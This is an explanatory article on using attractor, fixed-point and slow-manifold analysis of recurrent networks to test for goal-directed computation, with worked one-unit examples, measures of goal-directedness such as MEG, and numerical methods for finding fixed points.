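# Attractor and fixed-point analysis as a test for goal-directed computation in neural networks

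## What are fixed points, attractors and slow manifolds in a neural network?

Fixed-point analysis is a method for working out how a trained neural network performs its task. It treats the network as a dynamical system, a set of variables plus the rules by which they change over time. The analyst looks for states in which the network's activity stops changing, or nearly stops, and then studies how activity behaves near them. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained recurrent networks on small memory and pattern-generation tasks and inferred each network's mechanism from these states. Neuroscientists have used the same mathematics to model memory for more than four decades, and Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, argue that the brain itself computes using such states.

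A network that works towards an outcome over many steps may have to keep a record of that outcome while it works. A state to which the network's activity keeps returning is a natural place to look for that record, so attractor and fixed-point analysis appeals to people who want to know whether a network has goals. Judging whether the search can succeed is harder and requires some precise terms.

### A network as a moving point

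A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next. At each step an update map F combines the hidden state h(t) with the current input x(t):

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) describes the simplest design for newcomers. F multiplies the old state by one matrix of weights and the new input by another, adds a constant called the bias to each unit, and passes the result through a curve such as tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Training sets the weights and biases. After training, F stays the same while the state changes.

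The hidden state of a network with 100 units is 100 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional state space. As the network runs, this point traces a path called its trajectory.

When the input x is constant, a fixed point is a hidden state h* that the map sends back to itself, so that h* = F(h*, x). A fixed point is stable if the state returns to it after a small disturbance, like a ball that settles back to the bottom of a bowl. It is unstable if a small disturbance can send the state away, like a ball balanced on top of a hill that rolls off at the smallest push.

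### One unit that stores one bit

A single unit that feeds its output back to itself is enough to show most of this. Give the feedback a weight of 2:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + b)

Here b combines the bias and the input. When b is 0, the fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0, 0.9575 and −0.9575. The fixed point at 0 is unstable. If the unit starts at 0.01, its value roughly doubles at each step, through 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16, until the tanh curve flattens and the value levels off at 0.9575. From −0.01 it falls to −0.9575 in the same way. These two outer states are attractors. If something pushes the unit 0.05 below the upper one, the gap shrinks to about 0.009 after one step and under 0.002 after two.

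Each outer state is an attractor, a set of states that nearby trajectories converge to and then stay in. Khona and Fiete add that the set must be minimal. Without this condition, any large enough region around the resting state would also qualify. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all states from which trajectories converge to it. In the example, every positive number belongs to the upper state's basin and every negative number to the lower state's, and the unstable point at 0 separates the two basins.

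So the unit stores one bit, because if it starts positive and receives no further input, it stays positive. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) analysed the same unit with a variable feedback weight. Any weight above 1 gives the unit two attractors. With a positive weight below 1, its only fixed point is 0, and any value it holds decays to 0.

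In *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020), Vecoven, Ernst and Drion built networks from units whose feedback could rise above 1. They trained the networks to read a sequence of random numbers and reproduce the first one at the end. On sequences of 600 numbers, two standard gated designs, the LSTM and the GRU, had a mean squared error of about 0.99, where guessing scores 1. Networks of the new units reached 0.16, and a variant in which the units could adjust one another's feedback reached 0.0005.

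### Eigenvalues and time constants

The slope of the update map at a fixed point determines whether nearby states move toward it or away from it. For the single unit, this slope is 2(1 − h*²). It equals 2 at zero, so a small deviation from zero doubles at each step. At the two outer states, ±0.9575, the slope is 0.166, so a small deviation shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step.

With many units the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian J. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i's next value per small change in unit j's present value. Close to a fixed point a small deviation δ follows

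δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t)

and replacing the full map by this rule is what people mean by linearization. The rule becomes easy to read along the Jacobian's eigenvectors, the directions in which J stretches or shrinks a deviation without turning it. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue λ, so after k steps a deviation along that direction has grown or shrunk by λ^k. If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, as *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) states the standard rule, all small deviations die out and the fixed point is stable. One eigenvalue with a magnitude above 1 is enough to make it unstable. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the state spirals as it approaches or leaves.

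The size of λ translates into a time. A deviation falls to 1/e of its size, about 37%, after

τ = −1/ln|λ|

steps. That is roughly half a step for the outer states of the example (|λ| = 0.166), about 9.5 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9, 100 steps for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. At exactly 1 the deviation never fades. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used this time constant to measure the memory of networks that judge whether a review is favourable. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the average review ran to about 175. A word at the start could still count at the end.

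This is why researchers often treat eigenvalues near 1 as the mark of memory, but the one-unit example shows that memory doesn't always require them. Its eigenvalue is 0.166, so the effect of any small push fades almost at once. The unit still stores its bit forever, because the bit depends only on which basin the state is in. An eigenvalue near 1 preserves a graded quantity, such as how favourable a review has been so far, while a choice among a few options can be stored even when every eigenvalue is close to zero.

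The quick forgetting makes training harder. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts weights according to how much an early state affects a late error, and that effect is a product of Jacobians, one for each step. For the single unit near its upper state, the product over ten steps is 0.166 to the tenth power, or less than two parts in a hundred million. Bengio and colleagues proved more generally that the conditions that let a network hold a bit robustly against noise also make the training signal vanish. Training therefore may not find a stable state even when one would be useful for the task.

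Much of the neuroscience literature, including Sussillo and Barak, describes the network in continuous time, with an equation for the rate of change of the state. A fixed point is then a state whose rate of change is zero. An eigenvalue with a negative real part means decay, and one with a real part near 0 means memory. Over a time step of length Δt, a continuous-time eigenvalue μ corresponds to a factor of e^(μΔt), so this rule agrees with the discrete-time one, in which a magnitude below 1 means decay and a magnitude near 1 means memory.

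### Flipping the bit

A memory is useful only if something can change it. An inhibiting cue would do this by making b negative. As b falls, the upper fixed point moves down from 0.9575 and the unstable point moves up from 0, until they meet where the slope 2(1 − h²) equals 1, at h = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. A fixed point at h needs b = artanh(h) − 2h, where artanh is the inverse of tanh, so they meet at b ≈ −0.533. Below that value of b, the upper state no longer exists, and the unit falls to the lower one. Dynamicists call this collision a saddle-node or fold bifurcation.

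Whether a cue flips the bit depends on its strength and length. If the unit starts at the upper state and receives b = −0.5, it falls to 0.80, stays there however long the cue lasts, and climbs back when the cue ends. At b = −0.6, the unit takes 12 steps to cross zero. If the cue ends after 11 steps, the unit returns to the upper state, but if it ends after 12, the unit continues down to −0.9575 and the bit has flipped. At b = −1, three steps are enough. Bengio and colleagues describe the same behaviour in general terms. Inputs weaker than a critical value never change the unit's sign, however long they last, while stronger inputs change it after a finite number of steps, which decreases as the input grows. A larger feedback weight raises the critical value.

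So when b is between −0.533 and +0.533, where the unit rests depends on its history as well as on b. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) shows this in a closely related one-neuron model. As the bias ramps up and then back down, the neuron switches at a different value in each direction.

Just past the collision, at b = −0.54, there is no upper fixed point, but a unit passing 0.707 moves by less than 0.004 per step, and the whole descent takes roughly forty steps. The state near 0.707 is a slow point, one that the update map changes very little. In a ten-step task, it would be hard to tell from a true fixed point. Trained networks probably contain many slow points because, as *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) explains, a true fixed point holds its state for infinite time, while training covers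 only finite periods. An optimization procedure can search for both slow points and fixed points.

A network's fixed points depend on its input, so they move when the input changes. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies this in the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates its state over a series of internal ticks. If the context is frozen at any one tick, the network has a strongly attracting fixed point, whose largest eigenvalue has a median magnitude of 0.15. But the context changes at every tick, which moves the fixed point, and the state trails one update behind it.

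### Saddles, lines and loops

A network of two units can have saddles, a kind of fixed point that one unit cannot have. Take two copies of the example that do not influence each other, both with b = 0. Each has three fixed points, so the pair has nine. Four are stable, with each unit at its upper or lower state, so the pair stores two bits. At (0, 0) both directions are unstable. The remaining four, such as (0, 0.9575), are saddles, with one unstable direction (eigenvalue 2) and one stable direction (eigenvalue 0.166). A marble placed towards the front or back of a horse's saddle behaves similarly, rolling to the middle and then dropping off one side. Sussillo and Barak point out that saddles deserve attention in large networks because a saddle with a single unstable direction can gather trajectories from a large part of state space and then send them to one of two attractors, depending on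 the side on which they leave. Such a saddle provides at least the mechanics of a decision.

A handful of separate attractors stores graded quantities badly. If we replace the tanh unit with one that adds its input to its old value, h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t), the slope is 1 everywhere. Without input, every state is then a fixed point, so the unit holds whatever total it has reached. In a larger network, a continuous curve of fixed points is a line attractor if deviations off the curve die away. The state then behaves like a ball in a level trough, which rolls back to the floor when pushed up the side but stays where it stops when pushed along the floor. Miller (2016), in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*, notes that noise along the line also accumulates, which is a drawback.

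A slow manifold is a low-dimensional surface that attracts trajectories quickly and along which they then drift slowly, like a ball that drops to the floor of a slightly tilted trough and then creeps along it. This is a stronger notion than a collection of slow points, because slowness at a point concerns that state alone. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) works with a condition called normal hyperbolicity, which requires the gap between fast approach and slow drift to hold over the entire surface. Exact line attractors need finely balanced weights, so a trained network may well have a version with slow drift along the line instead.

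Activity can also settle into a repeating cycle. A limit cycle is an isolated closed loop of states, and nearby trajectories converge to a stable one, much as a clock's pendulum returns to its usual swing after a nudge. The one-unit example has a crude analogue: if its weight is changed from 2 to −2, it eventually alternates between 0.9575 and −0.9575 at every step, from almost any starting state.

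### Why a goal might need a stable state

Suppose a network controls a simulated animal. At the start of each trial, a light marks the left or right door and then goes out. The animal then walks fifty steps down a corridor, where its observations are the same on both kinds of trial. If it still ends at the correct door, the network's hidden state must have differed between left and right trials the whole way, because nothing else distinguished them. Two attractors would maintain this difference despite noise, with the light determining which one the state enters.

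Attractors are one of several ways for a network to hold a memory. A deviation along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99 shrinks by only about 40% in fifty steps, which may leave plenty to act on. Miller adds that the phase of an oscillation retains a trace of past pushes, and that theorists have proposed chains of saddles as a basis for memory. If the animal could lean towards one wall and see which wall was near, its position would carry the information, so the hidden state would not have to. The network could therefore remember a door without an attractor. We also learn little from finding an attractor alone, since the same unit, with the same eigenvalue of 0.166, could as easily store that the last light was on the left.

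## When does a computation count as goal-directed?

A memory of the correct door and a memory of the last light can have identical dynamics, so an attractor counts as a goal only if it meets some further condition. The researcher Alex Flint has proposed a definition of optimization that looks like a good place to start. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction to a small set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. For example, if a vandal knocks down a wall of a house under construction, the crew rebuilds it and still finishes the house in the plans.

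This is a claim about attractors, with the target set as the attractor. The clause about disturbances adds little, because a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will reach the target anyway. The one-unit memory therefore qualifies as goal-directed, though few people would say that its goal is to reach its upper state, 0.9575.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* makes the definition exact for a simulated grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A pattern of live cells is robust for a target set P within a set of surroundings C if the simulation reaches P whichever surroundings in C the pattern starts in. The basin is the largest C for which this holds. A larger C or a smaller P means more optimization. One pattern, the eater, destroys small moving patterns called gliders that run into it, and ends up alone on the board whichever gliders it started with.

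### Balls, gases and the size of the target

A ball in a bowl also meets the definition, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim. Flint accepts this. *Defining optimization*, a reference page on the theory of agents, also counts attractors as optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting kind.

Comparing the size of the target with the size of its basin gives a reason not to count a gas spreading through a box as goal-directed, though it too seems to qualify. Take 100 molecules and record only which half of the box each one is in. There are 2^100 arrangements, and about 96% of them have between 40 and 60 molecules in the left half. A gas that starts entirely on the left soon reaches this target, which includes nearly all the possible arrangements. One natural measure is the base-2 logarithm of the basin's size divided by the target's size. The gas scores 0.05 bits,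 while a ball that can start in any of 1,000 places and always stops in the same one scores about 10.

However, the score depends on how we count states. If we describe the gas only by the number of molecules on the left, there are 101 states, of which 21 are in the target, and the score rises to 2.3 bits even though the molecules behave exactly as before. Similarly, a program that sets a variable to zero scores 8 or 64 bits depending on how much memory the variable takes up. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* lists several candidate measures of size, including the number of states and the length of the shortest description, but does not choose between them.

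The variety of disturbances a system can overcome distinguishes an agent from the ball better than their size does. If someone builds a ridge across the bowl, the ball stops behind it, but a capable robot with the job of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. The robot is also easier to retarget, because changing a few numbers in its memory would make it carry the ball somewhere else, while redirecting the ball alone requires reshaping the bowl. This flexibility may have a drawback, since a disturbance that alters those numbers changes the target rather than just delaying the ball's arrival.

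### The attractor of an agent and its world

Flint's configurations include the surroundings, so they cover the building site as well as the crew. Fixed-point analysis usually examines only the hidden state, with the input held constant, so the two approaches can lead to very different descriptions of the same system.

Consider a controller that heats a room to 20 degrees. Its hidden state h is the gap between 20 and the room's temperature w, and each step of heating closes 30% of that gap:

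h(t+1) = 20 − w(t)

w(t+1) = w(t) + 0.3 h(t+1)

If an analyst holds the room at 15 degrees, the hidden state goes to 5 in one step and stays there. At 18 degrees, it goes to 2. The controller has one fixed point for each temperature, with an eigenvalue of 0, so it has no memory. When the heating can change the room, the temperature climbs from 15 to 16.5, then to 17.55, and continues towards 20. The joint system has a single attractor at w = 20 and h = 0, and its slowest eigenvalue is 0.7. The number 20 is a constant in the update map, but no attractor of the isolated hidden state corresponds to it.

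A network can also have attractors that are not attractors in Flint's sense. The one-unit memory has two attractors when studied alone, but neither affects anything in the world if nothing reads its output. Finding an attractor in Flint's sense generally requires closed-loop trials, in which the network's actions change its inputs.

### Predicting behaviour from a utility function

A different approach ignores the mechanism and asks whether a goal helps to predict what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting it. On their definition, behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimizes some utility function predicts it well. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher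 for better ones. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG_U(π) = max_{π′ ∈ Π_U} E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action, and U is the utility function. The sum runs over the decisions D. Pa_D is what directly influences a decision, such as the position of some food, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how well a model policy π′ predicts the actual choice, and the second measures how well random guessing does. E_π averages the difference over the system's real behaviour.

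For every average utility that a policy could achieve, the set Π_U of model policies includes the most random policy that achieves it. The set therefore covers imperfect agents as well as perfect ones. In a single decision, these policies choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β describes how reliably the agent picks the better option.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best model policy also picks the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse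 that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because reliable avoidance counts as equally strong evidence of a goal.

The score also depends on the size of the target. MacDermott and colleagues computed it for optimal policies in a 4-by-10 grid as they enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The score with respect to the actual reward fell, because more policies would have done well by luck. It stayed high when they searched over many utility functions instead, because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

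However, MEG doesn't exclude the ball in the bowl. Suppose the ball starts to the left or right of the bottom, and we treat its direction of motion as a decision. It always moves towards the bottom, so it scores 0.69, like the perfect mouse. The formula compares the goal hypothesis only with random guessing, while the laws of physics would predict the ball's motion just as well without a goal.

The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the "goal" can be its own sequence of actions. The score also covers only the situations the system meets, so a spurious goal can score as well as the real one until circumstances change. For these reasons, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding a network's internal algorithm could have advantages, and they plan to apply MEG with utility functions defined over hidden states.

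### Is there a fact about which goal a system has?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this sort can be objective. In their view, a score describes the fit between a system and the model somebody chose for it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples test the MEG formula, which works fairly well on them. In a grid without cheese, every walk is equally good, so a mouse that seeks cheese looks like one that wanders, and MEG gives both zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. But a tie at zero seems right where no behaviour could provide evidence of a goal. Their example of two mice is a harder problem for MEG, because each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number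 of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard's broader case begins with the granularity of goals. A mouse that runs to some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, one of its ingredients or an end to its hunger. Whatever conditions we list as the goal, we can add another that the past behaviour also satisfies. This is correct for any fixed record of behaviour, but an experimenter can extend the record. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and an experimenter can test this by swapping the cheese. Such tests will never leave exactly one possible description of the goal, but they can rule out many, and which ones they rule out depends on what the mouse does.

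The second argument is multiple realizability, meaning that different mechanisms can implement the same goal. Two networks may pursue the same outcome with quite different internal states, and a single network may contain several mechanisms for it. This is a serious problem for training a goal detector on some networks and using it on others, but much less of a problem for studying one network at a time. Similarly, a pendulum clock and a quartz clock keep time by different mechanisms, but we can open either one and find out how it works.

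They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse that searches only for something yellow will reliably get cheese in a grid where cheese is the only yellow thing, although it has no representation of cheese as such. An analyst who knew everything about the mouse but nothing about the grid could not predict that it would get cheese. This is a good reason to study the agent and its world together, as Flint does. The outcome is still a matter of fact, because adding a yellow block to the grid would show what the mouse follows.

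These arguments count against the idea that a single number could measure a system's goal-directedness without anyone first choosing candidate goals. They don't rule out the more modest claim that, among a specified set of outcomes and under specified disturbances, the system reaches a particular one. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

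### The experiment on 1,000 classifiers

To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear feed-forward networks, which carry no state from one input to the next, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of random points, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights, and both kinds performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks do not encode goals directly.

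A probe can fail even when the weights fully determine the task. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so that only the product ab matters, and one task needs a product of 6 while the other needs −6. The weight pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) solve the first task, and (2, −3) and (−2, 3) solve the second. No straight line through the plane of weights separates the two tasks, so a linear probe fails, even though multiplying the weights always identifies the task. A single-layer linear network does not have this ambiguity, because its weights directly describe the boundary between the clouds. If a probe could not tell the tasks apart in such a network, that would suggest their boundaries were nearly the same.

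Larger networks have many more equivalent weight settings. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) points out that reordering the hidden units leaves the computation unchanged, but a probe that takes the weights as a flat list gets different input, as if from a different network. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10^35 orderings.

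The chance result doesn't generalize, because other researchers have read training histories from raw weights. In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues used small runs of consecutive weights from a collection of 16,000 networks to recover much about how the networks had been trained. In *MLDS* (2021), simple classifiers were 87% to 100% accurate at identifying which of five sources had supplied a network's training data. With 100 possible sources, accuracy ranged from 3% to 46%, compared with 1% for guessing. *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (2025) also reports accuracy far above chance at identifying the class that a network detects, in a set of 10,000 networks. But these classifiers recovered facts about training, and a network's training data need not determine what it pursues.

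Herrmann and colleagues studied networks that are closer to recurrent agents. They trained 1,000 LSTMs on artificial languages and another 1,000 on rotated images of digits, then predicted each network's exact task. Methods that examined a network's outputs on chosen inputs did better than methods that read its weights. However, the output-based methods can't distinguish between two networks that produce the same outputs using different internal algorithms.

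An agent's weights may not reveal its goal if the agent has a memory. In the corridor example, the network has the same weights on left and right trials, so no probe of the weights could reveal which door it is heading for. Weights matter more when the target never changes, like the 20 degrees in the controller. A classifier that sorts points has no surroundings to act on, so it has no outcome to reach again after a disturbance. The experiment shows that one way of searching for goals can fail, but it provides little evidence about what fixed-point analysis could find in a recurrent agent.

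### Three separate claims

When people say that a network has a goal, they may be making any of these claims:

- The network stores a target. Its hidden state differs according to the outcome it is heading for, even when its current observations are the same.
- The stored target drives its actions. If an experimenter changes the stored value and nothing else, the network heads for the corresponding new outcome.
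- Its behaviour reaches the same target after disturbances and by new routes. If someone moves the animal or blocks the usual path, it still arrives.

Evidence that a network represents a goal can leave open whether that representation drives its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to navigate grids written as text. Their probes located the goal to within two squares on average, and about 82% of the model's moves were optimal for the map that the probes decoded. They then replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Replacing one layer at a time did not change the moves. Replacing all layers at once did, but only at the text of the grid or just before the answer, and replacing them at the text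 of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid. The model clearly holds information about the goal's location, but the evidence that this information drives its moves is still weak.

The heating controller is the opposite case. It returns the room to 20 degrees after any disturbance, although its hidden state stores no target. The ball also recovers from pushes, but it can't find a new route when a ridge blocks its way.

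An animal could also remember which door is correct, use that memory to choose between two fixed sequences of fifty steps, and then follow the chosen one without looking. Changing the memory would change where the animal ended up, but moving the animal sideways halfway along would leave it facing a wall. If nobody disturbs it, it reaches the right door every time and gets the same MEG score as an animal that steers.

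## How are fixed points found in a trained network?

For the one-unit memory, we could find the fixed points by solving h = tanh(2h). This is rarely possible for networks with hundreds of units, so analysts search for their fixed points numerically. Sussillo and Barak turned the search into an optimization problem, and much of the later work follows their procedure.

### The search procedure

The procedure relies on a function that measures how far the state would move in one step:

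q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

The bars denote the length of a vector. Sussillo and Barak compare q to kinetic energy, because it is half the square of a speed. It is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. The steps are:

1. Freeze the trained weights and choose an input x to hold constant.
2. Run the network on its task and record many of the hidden states it visits.
3. Starting from each recorded state, adjust h by gradient descent or a similar method to make q as small as possible.
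4. Keep the end points at which q is below a chosen threshold.
5. Merge end points that are almost identical.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and count the eigenvalues with a magnitude above 1, which gives the number of unstable directions.

Sussillo and Barak searched for fixed points in a 1,000-unit network that stored three bits, starting from 600 states, and found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions each.

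Golub and Sussillo released a toolbox in 2018, *FixedPointFinder*, that automates the procedure. The ecosyste.ms catalogue lists it for both PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common libraries for building networks. The CANNs library offers a similar tool. The amount of computation is easy to control, since it grows with the number of starting points and the number of optimization steps for each.

### Why minimizing q finds saddles

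For the one-unit memory, q(h) = ½(tanh(2h) − h)². This function is zero at −0.9575, 0 and 0.9575, and has local maxima at −0.44 and 0.44. Minimizing q from a starting value between 0 and 0.44 therefore leads to the unstable fixed point at 0, while starting from a larger value leads to the one at 0.9575.

Suppose we start at 0.3. Simulating the network moves the state through 0.54, 0.79 and 0.92 towards the attractor. Gradient descent on q with a step size of 1 instead moves the state through 0.20, 0.07 and 0.004 towards the unstable point at 0. The search can reach this point even though the network moves away from it, because q depends only on how fast the state would move, not on the direction.

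Running the network backward would also find 0, because a point that repels in every direction becomes an attractor when time is reversed. Sussillo and Barak point out that neither forward nor backward simulation will find a saddle, because some directions lead away from it in both cases. With two independent copies of the unit and starting points chosen uniformly from the square between −1 and 1, minimizing q leads to a saddle from about 49% of the starting points, to an attractor from 31%, and to the fully unstable point at (0, 0) from 19%.

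The search can also stop where there is no fixed point. The gradient of q is

∇q = (J − I)ᵀ (F(h, x) − h)

where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ denotes the transpose. It can vanish while the state is still moving if J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. This happens at the slow point of the one-unit memory at b = −0.54, where q has a local minimum at h = 0.711, with a value of 6.4 × 10^-6. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost.

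### Choosing the input, the starts and the threshold

A network's fixed points depend on its input, so the analyst must choose an input to hold constant. Sussillo and Barak used zero input for the three-bit memory because its inputs were brief pulses and they wanted to know what the network did between pulses. Another of their networks produced a sine wave whose frequency depended on a constant input. They kept that input on during the analysis because the fixed points that explained the oscillation did not exist without it.

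With text, no single input is an obvious choice. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used an input of zeros for their review classifiers, then repeated the analysis with the average of all the word inputs and got the same results. However, the average was very close to zero, so the repeat was a weak test.

*Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* studied agents that receive their last action as an input and never stand still, which makes it harder to choose a constant input for the analysis. The researchers fed in the average of the four possible actions and simulated the network until it settled. After about 25 steps, they could decode the agent's position less accurately, which suggested that the state was moving on to irrelevant fixed points. An artificial constant input can therefore drive the network to states that the agent doesn't use.

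Which fixed points the search is likely to find depends on where it starts. States the network visits are sensible starting points because they lead to fixed points near its actual activity, but the sample should include transitions. For example, if an input of b = −1 lasting three steps flips the one-unit memory, the unit passes through 0.72, 0.42, −0.16, −0.31 and −0.55. The middle three values are close enough to 0 for the search to find the unstable fixed point. A search started only from resting states would find only the two attractors. Sussillo and Barak avoided this problem by sampling from every possible transition between their network's memories.

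Published searches differ greatly in how many starting points they use. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started from 10,000 states that its network had visited. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six starts for each rhythm its network produced, consisting of the average state and five slightly displaced copies. Six nearby starts may be enough to find a fixed point close to typical activity, but they reveal little about the rest of the state space.

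Researchers then keep only the points where q is below the threshold. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a threshold of 10^-8, as did *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), a study of networks that classify users' requests. The rhythm study used 10^-10, and the default tolerance in CANNs is 10^-12. Sussillo and Barak varied theirs from 10^-19 to 10^-4 when they looked for slow points.

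These numbers are not directly comparable, because papers scale q differently. With the formula above, a threshold of 10^-8 allows a speed of 1.4 × 10^-4 per step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out the factor of ½ and divided by the number of units, so in a network of 200 units the same threshold would allow a speed ten times higher. The rhythm study left out the ½ but did not divide by the number of units.

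At a distance d from a fixed point, along a direction with eigenvalue λ, q is about ½(1 − λ)²d², so the threshold on q determines how far from the fixed point an accepted point can be. For the attractor at 0.9575, where λ is 0.166, a threshold of 10^-8 admits only points within 0.00017. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.999, it admits points up to 0.14 away. The search therefore locates a fixed point less precisely along slow directions than along fast ones. This is one reason a search near a line attractor returns a string of points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500, but that count probably depends on the number of starting points as well as on the network.

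The right threshold depends on the task. The ghost at b = −0.54 would fail a threshold of 10^-8, though it behaves much like a fixed point in a short task. A looser threshold would include it, along with other slow states that may play no part in the computation. Sussillo and Barak settled on 10^-10 as a compromise when they tried to replace a network with a series of linear approximations. A stricter threshold made each approximation better but gave them points over less of the region that the network used.

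### How would an analyst know that points were missing?

A finite set of random starts cannot guarantee a complete list of fixed points. Ten independent copies of the one-unit memory have 3^10 = 59,049 fixed points, far more than 10,000 starts could find. Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth derived the number and distribution of fixed points for a standard model of a chaotic network in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (2025). Their result indicates roughly how many fixed points to expect in networks of that kind, but it does not list those of a particular trained network.

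The simplest check is to add more starts and see whether new points keep appearing. Another uses the Lefschetz–Hopf theorem. This assigns each fixed point a score of −1 if its Jacobian has an odd number of real eigenvalues above 1, and +1 otherwise. If the update map sends a cube into itself, as it does in tanh networks, and no fixed point has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the scores of all the fixed points add up to 1. In the one-unit memory, the attractors score +1 each and the unstable point scores −1, for a total of 1. A search that found only the attractors would give a total of 2, which would show that it had missed a fixed point.

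The corresponding rule in continuous time assigns −1 to fixed points with an odd number of unstable directions and +1 to the others. For Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory, the 26 points add up to 8 − 16 + 2 = −6. Unless some of the network's fixed points are degenerate, the search must have missed at least seven, each with an even number of unstable directions. This need not undermine their account of how the network switches between memories, which relies on saddles with one unstable direction, but it means that a successful analysis can rest on an incomplete list. The check doesn't detect every gap, because a missing +1 and a missing −1 cancel out.

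### Following a curve through the fixed points

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, replaced random starts with a walk along a curve. They choose a direction c and look for all states where the network's next movement is parallel to it:

F(h) − h = αc

The number α can be positive, negative or zero, and the fixed points are the states where it is zero. A network of N units gives N equations in N + 1 unknowns, so the solutions usually form a curve, which Katz and Reggia call a directional fibre. A program follows the curve and records a fixed point whenever α crosses zero. With a single unit, the fibre covers every value of h, and α = tanh(2h) − h crosses zero at −0.9575, 0 and 0.9575.

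Katz and Reggia proved that, if the weight matrix is invertible and the curve is well behaved, the program can stay on the curve by taking small enough steps. Each step requires solving a system of N + 1 linear equations, usually several times. The proof does not guarantee that the program will find every fixed point, because a fibre can have several separate pieces and the program stays on one of them.

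They compared the walk with a solver that searches for local minima of the speed. On one 64-unit network, the walk found 694 fixed points that the solver missed, but missed 476 that the solver found. An analyst who needs good coverage would therefore benefit from using both methods.

### Exact solutions in piecewise-linear networks

Some networks use ReLU instead of tanh, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If we assume which units are positive, the update map is linear, and we can solve for its fixed point exactly. We then have to check that the solution has the signs we assumed.

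For example, a unit might follow h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + 1 when h is negative and h(t+1) = 0.2h(t) + 1 when h is positive. Assuming h is negative gives a solution of h = 2, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming h is positive gives h = 1.25, which is consistent and therefore a true fixed point.

M units have 2^M combinations of signs, which is over a million for 20 units. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), introduced a shortcut called SCYFI. When a solution contradicts its assumed signs, the algorithm adopts that solution's signs and tries again, as we did in moving from 2 to 1.25. After a set number of failures, it restarts from a random combination. It can also find cycles, which minimizing q would miss.

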